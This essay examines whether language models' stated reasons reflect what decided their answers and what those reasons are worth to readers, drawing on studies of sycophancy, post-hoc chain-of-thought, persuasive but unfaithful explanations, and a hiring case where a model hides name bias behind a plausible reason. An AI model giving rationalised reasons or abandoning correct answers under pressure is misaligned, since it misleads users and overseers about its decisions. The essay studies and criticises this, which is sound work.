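One proposed difference between people and models is that people can come to hold a reason by giving it, as Leite argues. There is some evidence that explaining a choice changes people. In the Singaporean experiment, people's preferences shifted towards the face they believed they had chosen, even if they had actually rejected it. The shift appeared within minutes but did not last for days or weeks. A change in which face people liked also doesn't show that the reason they gave had become their ground for liking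 it. Models show something comparable. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer presented as its own, but not to one presented as another model's. So the short-term effect on people is established, but it is an assumption that only people can adopt their reasons.

People who give bad reasons also lose trust over time, because their colleagues remember. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nothing is bad for a model, it has nothing comparable to lose, though the company that sells it can lose customers. The assumption that this risk makes people's reasons more faithful is doubtful. Listeners can penalise only what they detect, and they can detect a weak reason far more easily than a good reason that played no part in the decision. Nobody in the stocking experiment would have lost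 credibility by praising the weave. Reputation might even encourage people to replace an embarrassing true reason with a respectable false one.

Nisbett and Wilson's results count against a third suggestion, that listeners are used to human errors, such as excuses, and can allow for them. Outsiders shared the participants' mistaken ideas about what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which the presence of bystanders made people less likely to help someone in distress. The participants denied that the bystanders had affected them, and people who only heard about the experiments also predicted no effect. A listener who shares the speaker's wrong theory will find the explanation convincing. The decision scientists' predictions show that even specialists misjudge how well people explain themselves. Models may make stranger errors than people do,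 but they learn to explain themselves from human writing, so their false explanations can sound just as familiar, as Claude's description of carrying the 1 does.

The difference in scale is easier to establish. Suppose that 500 companies each have a recruiter who screens 200 applicants a year. A recruiter who favours certain names exposes 200 applicants to that bias, but if all the companies use one model with the same bias, 100,000 applicants face it, and someone rejected by one company may face it again at the next. How far a model's errors repeat across companies has to be measured, since its bias can vary with the wording of the prompt, and human recruiters may share biases too. A model is also easier to test because a colleague can swap the names a thousand times and get a fresh ranking each time, whereas a human recruiter would soon notice.

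Scale justifies demanding more testing of models than of individual people, and perhaps better accounts of the models' decisions, but it doesn't make any particular reason weaker support for a claim.

### What parity would show

If no difference between people and models defeats the parity argument, it shows only that giving a reason other than the one that led to its answer does not by itself prevent a model from justifying that answer. The reason must still be good, and the person asking must be able to assess it or have some other basis for relying on it.

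Even if a model explains itself as accurately as people do, that is no reason to believe its account. The shoppers' denials were typical, but that did not make them accurate. Likewise, a model's explanation that leaves out a candidate's name is no more accurate just because a human recruiter would have left it out too. Hughes asked what decided the ranking, and pointing out that people often get such questions wrong does not answer him.

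## Whether a model is bound by the reasons it gives

A reason is itself an assertion, so a speaker who gives one takes on a further commitment. When the model in case B ranks Bennett first because of her longer experience, it claims that she has more years in the trade than Hughes and that more years make a better warehouse manager. The recruiter can challenge either claim, and the model must then support or withdraw it.

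### Treating like cases alike

If eight years' experience puts Bennett first, it should also put anyone else with the same record first, unless something counts against them, such as having no forklift licence. The colleague in case B changes only the names, so the model has no other difference to point to. Citing experience therefore commits it to ranking the eight-year résumé first under Hughes's name too. Instead it ranks the five-year résumé first and cites breadth, which would have been a reason to rank that résumé first before the names changed.

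What follows from a reason depends on what else the speaker accepts. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, illustrates this with an example from Brandom. "It's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is not. Similarly, eight years at one company might suggest depth to one employer and a narrow outlook to another. Either view is defensible, but a speaker comparing two candidates, Bennett and Hughes, can't apply one view to Bennett and the other to Hughes without explaining why.

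Models sometimes change their standards like this. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on paired questions. Across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18% of flagged pairs were ones where the model used the same facts in both replies but reasoned from them differently.

The two rankings in case B come from separate conversations, and the model may have had no record of the first when it wrote the second. Forgetting would not excuse a human recruiter, and it doesn't excuse the model if the model counts as one speaker across conversations. If each conversation counts as a new speaker, neither speaker has contradicted itself, but then the model is bound by a reason only within the conversation where it gave that reason. An employer that screens applicants in many conversations needs the model to be consistent across them.

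### Muhammad's exchange with Claude

In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban and favoured regulation. It argued that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort". It also listed risks such as dependency and loss of privacy. Muhammad then challenged this position in two ways.

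In one probe, Muhammad changed the vocabulary, asking Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that companies might exploit lonely people for profit but still opposed a ban, arguing that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that manipulation weakens the appeal to free choice. Claude did not revise that appeal or explain why exploitation should lead only to regulation.

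In the other probe, Muhammad introduced a conflict by stipulating that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would become "more defensible" if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its claim about comfort was false, and it did not support a ban. Muhammad concludes that Claude could describe how a rational speaker would revise a position but did not fully revise its own.

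That verdict on the second probe seems harsh. People who are asked to suppose a finding don't have to assert it, so a conditional reply was reasonable. AI companions could also comfort some people while harming users on average. And Claude's appeal to freedom did not depend on the benefits, so losing them did not oblige it to support a ban. The first probe is better evidence, because Claude itself accepted the point about manipulation but did not revise its argument from free choice.

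Muhammad anticipates the complaint that this standard is too strict, since people also forget what they said and hedge when caught out. Muhammad replies that Brandom requires only a practice in which a conflict can force a speaker to make a correction that binds them from then on, not that speakers keep perfect track of their commitments. If a person hedges today, others can remind them tomorrow and hold them to what they said. Muhammad thinks that nothing holds Claude to its words in this way, and that readers supply the continuity between its replies.

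This reply may be right, but it doesn't depend on the exchange. Even if Claude had withdrawn its claim outright, that would not have shown that the withdrawal still bound it the next day. Muhammad also concedes that the test is narrow. It is one conversation with one model, with no repeats and no human comparison, so it can't show how often models respond like this.

### When a reason fails

According to the refutation argument, speakers who don't rely on the reason they gave have no cause to drop their claim when that reason fails. Models seem especially open to this charge because they can easily produce a replacement reason. A direct test would be to refute the reason a model gave and check whether it drops the claim if nothing else supports it and keeps the claim if something does. Rastogi's experiment with film profiles was close to such a test, and its results were mixed.

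In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested both halves of this standard on ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate scores higher than B, so the answer should change.

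The models were always right at first. After one reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They often treated the loss of one reason as the loss of the claim. When they could reason briefly before answering, they kept the correct answer 74.5% of the time. Even then, some replies seemed to exclude the candidate who had lost priority and choose between the other two. The models also differed widely. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B kept a correct answer 17.1% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 91.1% of the time.

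Park and colleagues also found that telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped by an average of only 3.2 percentage points over four sets of questions. Training on the candidate task raised accuracy on that task by 44.5 points when the answer should stay the same, but by only 2 to 6 points on the other three sets.

The models gave up claims too easily, which is the opposite of what the refutation argument predicts. But the user had supplied the reason that failed, and the models had not offered it in their own defence. The user's withdrawal may also have suggested that the answer was wrong.

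In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) questioned nine models about the arguments they gave for their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of each argument, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. Two judge models then scored each defence. When the two disagreed about whether a defence had failed, people decided.

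Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scores. More often, they kept the verdict but qualified it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 54.8% of its scores and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "could". Claude behaved similarly in Muhammad's exchange, which suggests that the exchange was not an isolated case.

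Qualifying a claim can be an honest response. If the model in case B narrows its claim to say that Bennett is the better candidate provided that length of service matters most, Hughes at least knows what to dispute. But if it adds another condition whenever someone objects, nobody can hold it to a definite claim. Henselmans and colleagues cite the argumentation theorists Walton and Krabbe, who think dialogue becomes pointless when someone keeps evading like this or refuses to retract anything, however strong the objection. Henselmans and colleagues' scores show that a model narrowed its claim, but not whether it was right to do so. Critical questions don't refute a claim by themselves, so a model that kept its verdict may have been entitled to it.

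The same experiment compared the reasoning that came before a verdict with the justification that followed it. Models defended the earlier reasoning slightly better, by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 when averaged across models. The researchers showed them that reasoning again, which may have helped. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas for each model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning. In those cases, a user could refute the justification without addressing the argument the model started from.

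*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows how a model's claim can be independent of its stated reasons and still change when incorrect reasons are substituted. It reports that removing a model's written reasoning changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed answers more often, and on one set it changed more than half of every model's answers.

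### When nobody has refuted anything

A user can object without giving any evidence, as in "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes such pressure from feedback that supplies new information, and warns that training models to resist the pressure can make them worse at responding to the information. A model that withdraws a claim under pressure alone technically meets Shapiro's norm, which always allows retraction. But if the model had just given a good reason for the claim, that reason evidently wasn't enough to make it stand by the claim.

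Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much a reason protects a verdict against pushback. They replayed short conversations with eleven commercial models about 760,000 times. In each one, a model gave a verdict, the user pushed back, and the model answered again. To allow for chance, they compared every replay with one that was identical except that it left out the pushback.

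On 240 moral vignettes, a fairly confident statement of the opposite verdict made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38.1 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge that stated no verdict added only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to the mild challenge, which added 21.7 points, than to the stated verdict, which added 13.1. The effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on vignettes where a model's own answers varied than on those where it always gave the same answer. Yielding is easier to excuse when the model's answers varied, because it had no settled view.

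Huang and Zhang then replaced some of the earlier answers with either a bare verdict or a verdict plus a rationale that the same model had written. The rationale reduced the effect of a contrary opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect. Rationales did make models more likely to repeat an answer when nobody objected. So writing a reason makes a model somewhat more likely to keep its answer, but most of this effect seems to come from having written something, not from the argument. The researchers also tested arithmetic, where a written derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. One model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new working.

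Persistent pressure can make a model abandon very basic claims. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In one approach, they got a model to agree that it and the user were partners who needed shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. In another, they got models to concede that their knowledge was uncertain, then applied that concession to 2 + 2 = 4. Some models endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement, though some newer ones held out longer. The published conversations are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

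In the arithmetic example, the model did follow up the consequences of something it had said. It had conceded a general doubt that conflicted with 2 + 2 = 4. But when two commitments conflict, a speaker should give up the less secure one, which here was plainly the concession.

Even a coherent argument can lead a model to withdraw an answer it should have kept. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question they had just answered correctly, without saying that anyone disagreed. With their reasoning modes switched off, the models abandoned the correct answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 23.4% of the time.

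Adding a note that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The note was true but misleading, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong option. Models therefore give extra weight to reasoning they are told is their own. A person who learned they had once argued the opposite would also have reason to reconsider, but not to assume the older argument was better.

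A model that has switched answers will usually justify the new answer as readily as the old one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined 3,578 justifications that models gave after abandoning correct answers. An automated judge classed most of them as after-the-fact rationalisations that argued from the subject matter. Some others appealed to people or a consensus that the prompt had not mentioned. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

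A model's response to a user refuting its reason is therefore hard to interpret. A model that keeps the claim may have another good reason for it, while one that drops the claim may be responding to the refutation or only to the user's disagreement. Separating the last two explanations would require a control in which the user disagrees just as firmly but doesn't refute the reason.

Software can at least keep track of what a model has said. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a debating game in which a program records each participant's claims and supporting premises. Conceding a point adds it to the record, and retracting one removes it. The game ends if a participant retracts their opening claim. If such a record covered several conversations, it would show the conflict between the two rankings in case B, but somebody would still have to act on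 it.

### Whether a model can owe anything

Some philosophers think that only people keep track of commitments and entitlements. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that model outputs enter human practices of giving and asking for reasons, but that the model undertakes no commitments and assesses nobody else's. Only the people who receive the output enforce its correctness, and only people are accountable for it. On this view, having a commitment means that others can challenge and sanction you, and that you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement to it.

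Behaviour can't establish that a model has such a position, so a more capable model would be no closer to having one. For the same reason, the failures that Park and colleagues and Nikeghbal and colleagues found are not evidence that models lack one. The argument depends entirely on its account of what commitments are, and it leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it now lacks.

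Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, speakers claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and these claims depend on the speakers' relations to the world, to other people and to their own inner lives. Monti argues that chatbots are "linguistic machines" that lack all three relations. They can change a reply when someone challenges it, but they can't draw on experience to decide whether the challenge is right, and they can't revise the rules their developers impose. Showing users which training sources had influenced a statement would at least treat them as people owed an explanation, though Monti thinks the exchange would still not be reciprocal.

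This objection matters more in case B than in case A, because judging what makes a good manager and what is fair to applicants seems to require experience of the world, while checking 17 × 23 does not.

Butlin and Viebahn require that an asserter be open to sanction and that its outputs have the function of describing how things are. They argue that the outputs of models trained only to predict text lack this function. Further training for correctness, or for staying close to source material, may give the outputs this function, but the people who deal with the model still can't sanction it. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the model in case B asserts neither its ranking nor its reason, so neither can bind it.

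Brandom's work can also support a friendlier view of models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that his theory of meaning suits language models because it explains meaning by what follows from a sentence and does not require the speaker to have intentions. One can accept this and still deny that models have commitments. "She has eight years' experience" counts in favor of the same résumé whoever writes it, so people can point out that the two rankings conflict, but it doesn't follow that the model owes anyone an answer.

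### Who must answer instead

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which a person makes through an AI system. Suppose the company that employs the recruiter sends Hughes a letter, drafted by the model, saying the company chose a candidate with longer experience. The company has asserted this, just as if a secretary had drafted the letter. It must back the reason or withdraw it, and treat other applicants accordingly. It can't excuse itself by saying the model chose the wording.

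The employer can easily show that Bennett has more experience. But if the letter says that experience decided the matter, the employer knows no more than Hughes about whether that is true until somebody swaps the names and runs the model again. By passing on the model's account as its own, the employer takes on the burden of justifying it, which it can do only by testing the model.

A pupil who copies "391 = 17 × 23" onto a worksheet is answerable for it from then on. It is less clear who is answerable for an output that nobody has adopted. It seems reasonable to hold the company that supplies the chatbot to what it says about the model's reliability, and to hold those who use the model for a particular purpose to the claims they act on. Treating every output as the company's own assertion seems less reasonable, because the company would then have asserted both rankings in case B, as well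 as every answer that its model gave and then dropped under pressure.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects to assigning chatbots' speech to their owners, because people can't make sense of these conversations without attributing the speech to the chatbot itself. It argues that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. A user who asks "Why?" is addressing the chatbot and not a company that may never see the question, but this doesn't make the chatbot able to answer for what it said. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that language models can't make amends or pay penalties, and don't persist as a coherent thing.

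Muhammad concludes that in high-stakes settings, people should use models' explanations to support decisions, while responsibility stays with people who can be bound by a correction. In case B, those people are the recruiter and the employer, who can reopen the decision and compensate Hughes if his name is why he didn't get the job.

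## What the reasons give the person who asked

Whoever is accountable for a model's claim, the person who asked "Why?" still has to decide whether to believe it. If they would have found the model's reasons just as convincing when the claim was wrong, those reasons give them no more cause to believe it than the answer alone did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise.

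### How much a convincing reason is worth

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on some kind of question. A reader asks it to justify every answer, and accepts its reasons for 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and the reader accepts 760 of those. The other 200 are wrong, and the reader accepts 120. So 760 of the 880 accepted answers are right:

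probability that an accepted answer is right = (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 86%

The reader could have been 80% confident without seeing any reasons, so accepting them adds only about 6 percentage points to that confidence. The gain depends heavily on how many wrong answers the reader accepts, which is the only thing the table varies.

| Wrong answers the reader accepts | Confidence after accepting the reasons | Confidence after rejecting them |
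|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 60% | 86% | 33% |
| 0% | 100% | 17% |

If a model defends its mistakes almost as well as its correct answers, the reader is in the top row, and the model's reasons are nearly worthless. The pupil in case A gets very close to the bottom row by multiplying 17 by 23, since a wrong answer could pass only if the pupil slipped in the arithmetic. Readers can also gain confidence in the answers they accept by being stricter. A reader who accepted only half of the right answers but just 5% of the wrong ones could be about 98% confident in those they accepted, but would reject 400 of the 800 right answers in every 1,000 answers.

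The calculation doesn't refer to how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation helps the person who asked only if it makes wrong answers easier to spot, as when it reveals that the model followed a professor's hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating models' explanations as arguments for people to assess, rather than as accounts of the models' reasoning. For instance, a model might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. That recommendation fits poorly with their view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The pupil, for example, can safely cross 391 off a list of primes even if the model guessed.

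The percentages also depend on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the technical terms in an explanation may convince a patient, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed or the facts are invented. The same explanation could put the patient in the top row and the doctor near the bottom row.

### What explanations do to people's judgement

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accept right and wrong answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta, and varied whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. They defined an explanation as details about why the answer is correct, not why the model gave it, so the experiment concerns support for the answer.

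Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. For the reader in the Bayes example, an explanation would raise the acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect answers, while sources would widen the gap between them, and that gap makes acceptance informative.

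Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained contradictions. People relied less on those answers than on incorrect answers with a consistent explanation, or with none. This suggests that people take flaws into account when they notice them, though three is a small number. Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when the answer came with an explanation or sources. An explanation given unprompted may therefore prevent a follow-up question that would have exposed a mistake.

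The length of an explanation can mislead people too. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared kinds of explanation. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and showed them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that the participants could follow but probably not solve, so that the participants would have to depend on what the model gave them. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each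 correct judgement.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% |

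Palod and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4, and the trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Accepted answers were least often right in the group that saw no explanation. With groups this small, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

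Still, the gains are modest. If people accepted answers at these rates from a model that was right 80% of the time, the share of accepted answers that were right would be about 82% with no explanation, 84% with a one-sided argument and 85% with arguments on both sides. Only arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. This makes sense if the problem with a one-sided argument is what it leaves out.

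In the same experiment, Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. R1 wrote the traces while working towards its answers, though they may be unfaithful. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have been R1's report of its own reasoning. People seem to have judged how well they could follow the argument, which doesn't show where the answer came from.

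The style of an explanation is also a poor guide to the evidence behind it. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 225 argumentative texts by experts, other people and language models. The models' texts had about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without identifying a specific doubt, and more rhetorical flourish relative to the evidence they cited. A reader who assumes that a cautious tone means the evidence was carefully weighed will often be wrong.

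*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people could open the documents that an AI system had used as evidence. Some also saw an explanation of its verdict or of its uncertainty. People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had seen an explanation. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. The experiment doesn't show whether using the explanations made people rely on the AI more, since people who already trusted it may have seen little point in opening its sources.

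### Reasons that anyone can check

When readers can check a reason without trusting the speaker, they accept few wrong answers. Some of these reasons leave the reader more to check than others.

To check a quotation, the reader must at least confirm that the source contains the words and that the words support the claim. The reader also needs some reason to trust the source. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources, a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented sources, and an experiment in which people rarely clicked on the links. A source that nobody opens doesn't help anyone check the claim, and it may do harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the support is weak.

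A calculation is better because the reader can repeat it. The reader can also run code, but this shows only what the program does, which may not be what they asked for. Suppose the model in case A writes a short program that divides 391 by every whole number from 2 to 19 and prints those that leave no remainder. It prints 17, and the pupil can confirm by hand that 17 divides 391 without understanding the program. If the program had stopped at 13, it would have run without error and printed nothing, and the pupil might have concluded that 391 is prime. Finding no factor is good support for that conclusion only if the program tried every number it needed to.

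Formal proofs remove most of the remaining doubt. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

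Even then, someone has to make sure the computer checked the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward translation into Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

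A subtler mistake is to prove something true that isn't the advertised result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. But a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have assumed that the main theorem had been checked, much as the recruiter in case B might take proof that Bennett has eight years' experience as proof that she is the better candidate.

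### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

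A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
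4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

None of these checks concerns how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The hypothesis would be equally well supported whether Claude had followed a deep insight, tried thousands of dead ends or written a misleading trace along the way. The support view fits this case completely, since the claim is clearly justified whether or not anyone establishes what went on inside the model.

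Almost no readers will run the checks themselves, so they still have to trust the library, the checking programs and the people who reported the results. But these are largely independent of one another and of Claude. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to log the compilation of all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of other people obtained the same file and several unrelated programs accepted it, which largely answers the objection that Claude was checking its own work.

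The proof also shows that conclusive support can explain little. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will help explain its new ideas. The 17 million lines don't show where those ideas came from, so mathematicians who want to know will have to ask Alpöge or study the record of the work with Claude.

### Certificates of entitlement

Few claims outside mathematics can be checked this way, but a model could be required to show whatever support there is. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes such a rule for high-stakes uses such as elections, medicine and credit. An AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that the public, or an auditor on its behalf, can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is neither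 true nor false until somebody has proved or refuted it. Jülich applies this only to what a system may say, not to truth in general.

A certificate contains:

- the claim it supports, and what type of certificate it is;
- a witness, which is a finite piece of evidence that an auditor can check, such as guaranteed upper and lower limits on a score;
- the assumptions behind it and the range of cases it covers;
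- the date of the public record it draws on and the version of the system;
- the origin of the evidence.

In Jülich's example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a fictional minister took bribes for oil leases. The chatbot scores the public evidence from 0 to 1 and may assert corruption only at 0.7 or above, a threshold set by some public authority. At first there are only press reports and leaks, and the chatbot can guarantee only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81. Because that range includes scores on both sides of 0.7, it must answer "Undetermined", whereas an ordinary system might settle on 0.73 and reply that corruption is likely. Then a congressional committee publishes a report based on sworn testimony. The limits become 0.76 and 0.84, and the chatbot may assert that the minister was corrupt. If the report had cleared the minister and the limits had been 0.12 and 0.29, the chatbot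 could have denied the corruption.

When the chatbot abstains, it must also give the type of reason. The public evidence may be too weak, the question may fall outside the approved range, the limits may not settle the matter, or the system may have run out of computing time. Jülich argues that abstention is necessary because a system that always answered yes or no with a sound certificate could decide every question in its range, and real questions are seldom decidable in this way.

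Jülich's rule is stricter than Brandom's norm, under which speakers start out entitled to their claims and have to support them only when challenged. A machine under Jülich's rule would have no such default entitlement. That seems reasonable where a mistake could lose someone a loan or an election, but excessive for a question about the last train.

Jülich acknowledges several drawbacks. Guaranteed limits take extra computation and tend to widen as they pass through the layers of a large network, so the system will often abstain where an ordinary model would answer confidently. Frustrated users may go back to a model without the rule. Groups poorly represented in the data may get "Undetermined" more often, which could mean delays or extra scrutiny. Institutions must agree on the evidential standard and the threshold, and pay for people who can audit the certificates. A company could also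 report fewer abstentions by narrowing the range of questions the system covers. For large language models, Jülich suggests adding a checking layer to an ordinary model, since building the guarantees into the whole network isn't yet practical.

In the example, the limits guarantee what the chatbot's score is, but not that the score measures the strength of the evidence. If the scoring is poor, a valid certificate can accompany a bad verdict. Most of the support for the claim that the minister was corrupt comes from the committee's report, which a citizen can read without the score. Jülich accepts that a certificate doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. A Lean checker, by contrast, examines a proof of the claim itself. The most useful part of the proposal may therefore be its simple requirement that the system show its evidence and admit when there isn't enough.

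### Track record instead of reasons

A reader can also believe a model because it is usually right. The 80% in the Bayes example is a track record, and it accounts for most of the reader's confidence there. If the model were right 99% of the time, its answer without reasons would deserve more confidence than an 80% model's answer with reasons the reader accepts. For reasons alone to raise confidence from 80% to 99%, a reader who accepts 95% of right answers could accept no more than about 4% of wrong ones. On Brandom's account, too, speakers may back a claim by citing their own reliability.

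It is hard to know which track record applies to a question. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the hard ones. Its overall record is 80%, but someone with a hard question should start from 50%. Accepting the model's reasons would then raise their confidence to only 61%, rather than the 86% they would reach by starting from 80%. A model's record on arithmetic also doesn't help someone judge its answers about hiring, and a record from last year's model may not hold for its replacement.

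A record of how often a group of answers was right also doesn't show which of them were right. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people an AI system's confidence scores brought their trust closer to its accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong. People may also rely on a record too much. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that information about a system's accuracy can increase reliance on it, just as explanations can.

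Jülich objects that a good record doesn't by itself entitle a system to assert anything in public debate, because it gives citizens nothing to examine or dispute. The objection is persuasive in the corruption case, where the minister deserves an answer to the specific evidence, but less so for someone who just needs a correct answer and trusts a thermometer or a timetable because of its record.

For some questions, there is no record of how often the model was right. An employer who hires Bennett instead of Hughes will find out how well Bennett manages the warehouse, but not how well Hughes would have. The employer can count how often the people the model recommended did well, but not how often another candidate would have done better.

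### What checking can't tell Hughes

The recruiter in case B can confirm the years of service from the résumés and look for evidence on whether people with long service make better warehouse managers. But these checks cover only the candidates and the job, so the recruiter can't learn from them how the candidates' names affected the model.

A certificate would not reveal it either. Jülich's rule requires the winner's lowest possible score to exceed every rival's highest possible score. If the limits are 0.71 and 0.78 for Bennett and 0.60 and 0.66 for Hughes, the rule allows the model to rank Bennett first. After the colleague swaps the names, the five-year résumé could get the higher limits and receive an equally valid certificate. Hughes would learn that he scored lower, which he had already guessed, but not why. Jülich acknowledges that certification doesn't guarantee unbiased training.

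Standard reason codes have the same gap. Jülich points out that American lenders already include them in credit refusals. A code such as "insufficient length of service" could be true of Hughes, relevant to the job and easy to verify, and still leave out what decided the ranking.

The employer could delete the names and anything else that hints at them, then have the model or a person rank the résumés again. If Bennett still came first, the employer would have a better basis for choosing her, but Hughes would still not know what had decided the first ranking. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the colleague's test on the original résumés.
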